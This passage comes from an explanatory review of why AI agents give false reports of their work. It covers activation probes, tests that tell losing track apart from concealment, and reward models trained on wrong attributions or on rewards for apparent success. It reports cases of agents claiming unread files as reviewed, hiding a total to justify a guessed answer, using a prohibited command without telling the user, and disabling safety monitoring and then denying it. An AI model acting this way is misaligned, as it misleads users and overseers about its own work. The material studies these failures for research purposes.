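The probe may still have detected something other than falsehood. False reports made up 72% of the runs without a working download tool but only 34% of those with a similarly named file, so recognising the type of task would help it predict which reports were false. The probe also did worse without the activity from the first step, when the AI agent had read its instructions but nothing had gone wrong yet, so there was no false report to detect. However, Xu and colleagues showed that the probe still works on a style of prompt left out of its training,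 so it doesn't rely only on the wording of the prompt.

They also used the probe to correct reports. Whenever the estimated risk rose above 0.5, the software prompted the AI agent to check its claims against the evidence it had collected. With a neutral prompt, false reports fell from 57.9% to 19.3% for Gemma 3 and from 73.6% to 16.4% for Qwen3-8B. An instruction to be honest reduced false reports less, and combining the two reduced them most.

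The comparison included different prompts but not an AI agent that checks its work in every run, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the probe and how much from the extra check. If most of it came from the check, a company could get much of the benefit without access to a model's internal activity.

### Losing track, never checking or concealing

Suppose an AI agent opens 90 of 100 files and writes, "I reviewed all 100 files." There are at least three possible explanations:

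- **It lost track.** It can no longer work out which files it opened, perhaps because the conversation is very long.
- **It never checked.** It could have worked this out, but wrote the kind of sentence that normally ends a review.
- **It concealed the gap.** The fact that it had skipped files was available as it wrote the report, and it left the fact out to make the work look complete.

The sentence is the same in all three cases, so a false report alone is not evidence of intent to deceive. Xu and colleagues avoid the word "deception" for this reason. Training that rewards apparent success could encourage any of the three.

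Researchers can distinguish the explanations by changing what the AI agent has in front of it:

| Test | If it lost track | If it never checked | If it concealed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask afterwards which files it skipped. | It can't name them reliably. | It names them after looking back. | It names them or denies skipping any. |
| Tell it to look back over its work before it reports. | Little changes. | The report becomes accurate. | Little changes. |
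| Give it a list of unopened files before it reports. | The report becomes accurate. | The report becomes accurate. | The report may still be false. |
| Look for an internal signal of the skipped files as it writes. | There is no signal. | The signal appears only after a prompt to look back. | The signal is present. |

None of these tests is conclusive. A direct question can suggest its own answer, so researchers also need to ask it of AI agents that read everything. If, hypothetically, 80 out of 100 agents that skipped files said so when asked, but 70 out of 100 that read everything also said they had skipped some, their answers would be weak evidence of skipping. An instruction to look back can make an agent more honest as well as more careful. A probe can find information that has no effect on the report, so researchers would also need to edit the signal it found and see whether the report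 changes.

Nobody seems to have run this full set of tests, but some existing results fit one explanation better than another. An AI agent that misses a few documents out of 519 could plausibly have lost track, but this is much less plausible when the agent has read less than a tenth of the material. Losing track is also an unlikely explanation for some of the logs that Guo and colleagues examined. In one, a search for a patient's dose of a blood thinner returned "Dose found: None", and the AI agent then reported a specific dose.

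In the study by Xu and colleagues, these models often corrected their reports accurately when told to check. This is consistent with the models not having checked before they first reported, but it doesn't rule out concealment, because the instruction also told the AI agent to admit anything the evidence didn't support.

A model's written reasoning can be more direct evidence of concealment. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 describes a multiple-choice accounting question for which the model calculated an answer of 3,300. That wasn't one of the options, so the model guessed which option the answer key would give and picked that one, which was about 3,600. In its reasoning, it noted that showing a certain total would make the choice look inconsistent, and it decided to leave the total out. The user saw a calculation that seemed to lead to the chosen answer. Concealment is the natural explanation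 because the reasoning includes the motive for the omission.

Another example in the card looks similar but is weaker evidence. Opus 5 guessed the answer to a puzzle about folding a cube and then told the user that it had followed the diagonals across the faces. Its reasoning contains neither this analysis nor a plan to hide the guess. The model might have written the explanation that usually goes with such an answer without checking it against what it had done.

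In a third case, Opus 5 fetched a web page with a command its instructions prohibited, and didn't tell the user. It had argued in its written reasoning that the rule did not apply. Anthropic used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words, and the output included "deceptive" and "dishonest". This suggests that the model represented its behavior as dishonest while defending it in its written reasoning. But the translation may be imperfect, and those words could also appear if the model was only considering whether the action would be dishonest.

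Anthropic found misleading answers at least as serious as the accounting one in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. The true rate could be higher, because such answers are much harder to spot when the model's reasoning doesn't mention the omission. The same card reports that Opus 5 was substantially better than earlier models at disclosing bad or lazy work.

In some cases, there is too little public evidence to choose between the explanations. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had disabled safety monitoring during routine coding tasks and that one of them had then denied it. The reasons were still unknown, according to *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026).

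The right remedy depends on why an AI agent misreports its actions. If it loses track of what it did, it needs a better record. If it never checks its report against that record, a reminder may be enough. If it conceals what it did, asking it to check its own report is not a reliable safeguard, and someone else has to compare the report with the transcript.

In all three cases, it helps if the software lists the files that the AI agent and its subagents opened and attaches the list to the report, much as Smyth and colleagues did to measure overclaims. This would expose a review that skipped 40 files, whatever the reason. It would not have exposed the error in the database incident, because a list of opened files doesn't show that one of them was mislabelled.

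## Reward models trained on wrong attributions

An AI agent's report that names the wrong party misleads its readers. If a reward model also scores the report highly, training can make the agent's next version more likely to write similar reports. The reward model may fail to detect errors about who did what, its training labels may favor the wrong account, or the reward may go to the wrong party or step. Researchers have measured parts of all three problems, but mostly on tasks other than attribution.

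### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models learn from pairs of answers through the Bradley–Terry model, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the most common basis for their training. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a labeler prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

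Only the difference between the scores matters, as another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), points out. Scores of 7 and 5 give A the same 88% chance of winning as scores of 2 and 0, and equal scores give 50%. Conversely, if A wins a share *p* of comparisons, the score gap that fits is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is 2.20 when *p* is 90%.

Training adjusts the scores to reduce −ln *P*(preferred answer beats rejected answer), averaged over all pairs. For a single pair, this penalty is 0.11 if the model gave the preferred answer a 90% chance of winning and 2.30 if it gave a 10% chance. The reward model therefore learns to predict the labels. If the labels favor a false account of who deleted a database, a model that predicts them well will also favor that account.

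### Reward models and reversed roles

Suppose the AI agent in the database incident can answer "my subagent deleted the bookings" or "you deleted the bookings". If a reward model gives both answers the same score, training on its scores does not favor the true one. A small difference in length or tone could then determine which answer the AI agent learns to give.

One older study, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), tested this directly. The researchers trained reward models on people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They then reversed the participants' roles in some summaries and had the models score both versions. A model with 1.3 billion parameters scored the original higher 92.9% of the time, and one with 6.7 billion did so 97.2% of the time.

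The test was fairly easy, however, because the posts were short and reversing the roles may often have produced an implausible story. In one post from the same study, a friend had smashed the writer's phone. A summary said the writer had lost a good friend, and a human editor corrected this to a good phone. The reward model scored the corrected version 0.64 lower, which by the formula gives it a 35% chance of being preferred to the original.

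There seems to be no newer test that reverses roles. *RightDiff* (2026) lists the categories of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, as chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. *RM-Bench* (2024) comes closer, because one model writes both answers in a pair and the worse one contains a subtle error, but it has no separate category for roles. *reWordBench* (2025) changes the wording while keeping the meaning or the correct ranking, whereas a role test would keep the words and change the meaning. Current reward models probably do well on short answers, but this is an inference from the language models they are built on, which seldom confuse roles in a clear sentence.

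Transcripts are harder for reward models to judge. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, gave reward models and LLM judges pairs of transcripts in which AI agents had attempted the same job. In 275 of the pairs, the available tools were mostly irrelevant or unable to do the job, and the most common fault in the worse transcript was that the agent claimed to have used a tool it never called. Six reward models that return only a score picked the better transcript in 55% to 67% of these pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The best LLM judge reached 76%. These pairs also include other faults, such as unjustified refusals, so the figures don't show how often a false claim of tool use led a reward model or judge to pick the worse transcript.

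Wang and colleagues also found that judges often preferred an AI agent that made needless tool calls to one that just answered the question. Some judges gave an agent credit for repeating a failed call unchanged, which could not have helped. On the longest transcripts, several evaluators did worse than guessing.

### Labels that favor the wrong account

A labeler who sees only the two answers about the bookings cannot tell which is true. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that labelers may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, and "you asked me to delete it" is a confident answer.

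The effect of wrong labels depends on whether they are random. Suppose the better answer truly wins 90% of comparisons, and random slips reverse 20% of the labels. It now wins when it deserved to and the label is right, or when it deserved to lose and the label is reversed:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

A reward model that fits these labels perfectly learns a gap of ln(0.74 / 0.26), or 1.05, instead of 2.20. The same calculation gives the other rows:

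| Labels reversed | Comparisons the better answer wins | Learned score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 100% | 10% | −2.20 |

As long as random slips affect fewer than half the labels, the better answer still scores higher, though by a smaller margin. The same number of systematic errors can do more harm. Suppose labelers get 200 of a company's 1,000 comparisons wrong, all of them cases where an AI agent explains a loss of data. The overall error rate is still 20%, but the learned gap is −2.20 for explanations of data loss and 2.20 for everything else. The reward model therefore looks excellent in general but trains AI agents to give false explanations of data loss.

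Several experiments have measured the effect of random errors. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained language models directly on comparisons, with the same formula but no separate reward model. They reversed some labels at random and measured how often the resulting model beat one trained on the original labels, so a win rate of 50% would mean no damage. The win rate was 45.9% with 10% of labels reversed, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), making half of the labels arbitrary lowered a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 84% to 76%.

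Luo and colleagues repaired much of the damage by giving less weight to labels that the model strongly contradicted. With this method, the win rate stayed between 53% and 55% at every rate of label reversal. The method works because most labels are right, so the wrong ones stand out. In simulations, it was much worse at recovering the direction of the true preference when the errors depended on a feature of the answers than when they were random.

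Developers may also fail to notice wrong labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found that reversing 16% of labels halved the average score gap in one reward model, and reversing 33% did so in a larger one. Yet reversing 10% lowered the first model's accuracy by less than a point. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed what the models had learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps did little damage. Two reports that differ only in who did what would probably have a small score gap, so errors about roles might do disproportionate harm.

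Asking labelers to explain their choices may not help much in catching labels recorded by mistake. Wu had 50 people choose between answers and sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. The participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and some justified the choice they hadn't made. This suggests that a labeler could write a sensible explanation for a wrongly recorded label. The experiment doesn't show how many labels are wrong, because annotation services don't normally swap people's choices.

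### Twelve wrong verdicts

The best evidence on systematic errors comes from an experiment about capital cities. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A grader gave 1 for an answer it accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know". Some graders were LLM judges, and others made errors that the researchers had chosen.

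When a grader's errors have no pattern, the models trained with it hardly carry them over to new questions. One grader used an arbitrary rule that accepted 35% of the possible wrong answers. After the models were trained, it accepted 83% to 85% of their wrong answers to the training questions, so they had learned which wrong answers it would accept. On new questions it accepted only 35% to 36% of their wrong answers, about what chance would give.

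Grading errors about a whole category of questions did spread to new questions in that category. The 750 training questions included 12 about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly. When the grader accepted all 12 answers, the trained model refused to answer 5% of new questions of this kind that it had answered correctly before training. When the grader rejected all 12 and the training was otherwise the same, the model refused 90%.

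The model could still name the capitals. In runs with a strict LLM judge, blocking the words "I don't know" led the model to correctly answer 94% of the questions it had refused. Overall accuracy and refusal rates didn't reveal the problem. A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent it either, because the judges were all uncertain about former states.

A grader that consistently accepts "the user asked for it" after a vague request could similarly teach an AI agent to blame users whenever a request is vague. But this is an inference from results about capitals. "I don't know" fits any question, so a model may learn to say it habitually more easily than it learns to blame a particular party.

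### Rewards for apparent success

A grader that reads only the final report can't distinguish finished work from a false claim of it. Many training methods give a model several attempts at the same job and make the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. In this invented example, the grader gives 1 for a report of a complete review and 0 otherwise:

| Files read | Report | Reward | Reward minus average |
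|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | "I reviewed every file." | 1 | +0.33 |
| 60 of 100 | "I reviewed every file." | 1 | +0.33 |
| 60 of 100 | "I reviewed 60 of the 100 files." | 0 | −0.67 |

Training would make the overclaim more likely and the honest report less likely, and would give the AI agent no reason to read the other 40 files. A result from Yue and Vance suggests that overclaiming could spread to other tasks. When a grader favored long answers, the models gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Like extra length, a claim to have finished everything would fit almost any report. The result doesn't establish that such rewards caused the overclaims of AI agents that companies have released, because other parts of training could have caused them.

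Checking the work itself is safer than reading a report of it, but a check can also reward work that only appears to succeed. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined 300 patches that had earned a reward during training by passing automatic tests. The researchers found that 87 (29%) were wrong and 97 were right, but could not tell whether the other 116 were right. The true share of wrong patches was therefore between 29% and 68%.

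A patch can also pass the tests without being the AI agent's own solution, so someone has to check whose solution it is before rewarding the agent for solving the problem. The training method in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) sets the reward to zero if the agent relied on a leaked solution.

### Credit within a team

A common method gives the same reward to all the AI agents that share a job. In the museum log, the searcher reported the wrong ticket price and the team failed. A shared reward would penalise the calculator as much as the searcher, even though the calculator's sum was correct. If the checker had caught the mistake and the team had succeeded, the searcher would have earned a reward for reporting the wrong price.

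These errors partly average out. Suppose teams succeed 60% of the time when the searcher gives the right price and 30% when it doesn't. Over many runs, the searcher gets twice as much reward on average for a right price as for a wrong one, so it still learns to give right prices, but more slowly. A shared reward reinforces bad behavior if that behavior tends to go with success. For example, a searcher that guesses might help its team finish more often than one that admits it found no price.

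Some team members may also learn to do very little. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that one method with a shared reward doesn't directly address free-riding. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) found "lazy agents" in teams but traced them to the structure of the training formula, so a shared reward isn't the only possible cause.

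Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, measured what happens when subagents no longer automatically share the team's credit. Their teams answered research questions by sending subagents to search the web. An LLM judge labeled each subagent's report as helpful, neutral or harmful, and the label determined whether the team's result affected that subagent:

| Judge's label | Team did better than average | Team did worse than average |
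|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Reward | No effect |
| Neutral | Reward | Penalty |
| Harmful | No effect | Penalty |

Compared with shared credit, this raised accuracy on a set of hard search questions by 2.5 points. It also cut the number of steps by 24.5%, counting only the slowest of any subagents working at the same time. The modest gain in accuracy fits the idea that much of the misplaced credit averages out. The judge had an advantage over most reviewers because it had the right answer and the subagent's search results. When the judge wasn't confident, Wu and colleagues treated the report as neutral.

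Another approach is to test what each message contributed. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, replace one message in a team's log with an alternative and let the rest of the team finish the job, several times for each alternative. If a message leads to success in three out of four runs and the alternatives do so in one out of four on average, its credit is 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.5.

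With four runs per alternative, the rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with rankings based on 16 separate runs. The correlation was only 0.29 for a model trained to predict the value of each message. When used to train a team of two AI agents, the re-running method beat the stronger of two existing methods by 8 points on a mathematics test. But re-running a system helped only slightly with failure attribution.

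The method requires a log of everything that could affect the later steps. Chen and colleagues give no guarantee when an outside system has changed in a way the log can't restore. The database incident is such a case unless the company runs the test on copies of its databases.

Other methods use a language model to assign credit. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes one in which a model reads the whole conversation and assesses each AI agent's contribution. Models still miss the decisive step in most of the Who&When logs, so with this method, mistakes in attributing failures could become mistakes in training. *CausalFlow* (2026) reduces the risk by training on a corrected step only if the correction makes the job succeed. In the museum log, correcting either the searcher or the checker would pass this test.

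### When a check on the outcome is enough

Developers could avoid many of these problems by rewarding only the final outcome, since a program can check whether a job succeeded without working out who did what. In the coding tasks in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), the AI agent can't see the tests that grade the requested changes. Other tests cover what it must leave alone, and failing any of those reduces the reward to zero. A similar check in the database incident would require the test records to be gone and the production bookings to be intact. Under that check, the run would get no reward, no matter who issued the delete command or what the AI agent wrote afterwards.

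This works well when one AI agent does the job and the check covers everything that matters. It doesn't make the agent's report of its work more accurate, because an agent whose code passes every test can still give a false account of how it wrote the code. In a team, the check measures the team's success but not each member's contribution. Some jobs consist of attribution. If a company trains a model to review logs, the grader needs the correct answer to check whether the model named the right party. ReTAS used cases with a known cause for this reason.

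Another reply is that few comparisons depend on who did what. If 5% of them do, and labelers get 10% of those wrong, only 0.5% of all labels are wrong, and the average learned gap falls from 2.20 to about 2.15. A company that cares only about the general quality of its model's answers could reasonably ignore this.

The reply is weaker if the company wants to trust what its AI agents say about their own mistakes. The gap falls to 1.52 within the 5%, and it can become negative for a narrower kind of case where most labels are wrong. The 12 answers about former states made up only 1.6% of the training questions.

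A company could check for this problem by testing the reward model on those cases separately. It could take transcripts in which the software recorded who ran each command, then write an accurate report of each one and a second version that swaps two of the parties. The reward model should score the accurate version clearly higher, including when the false one blames the user.
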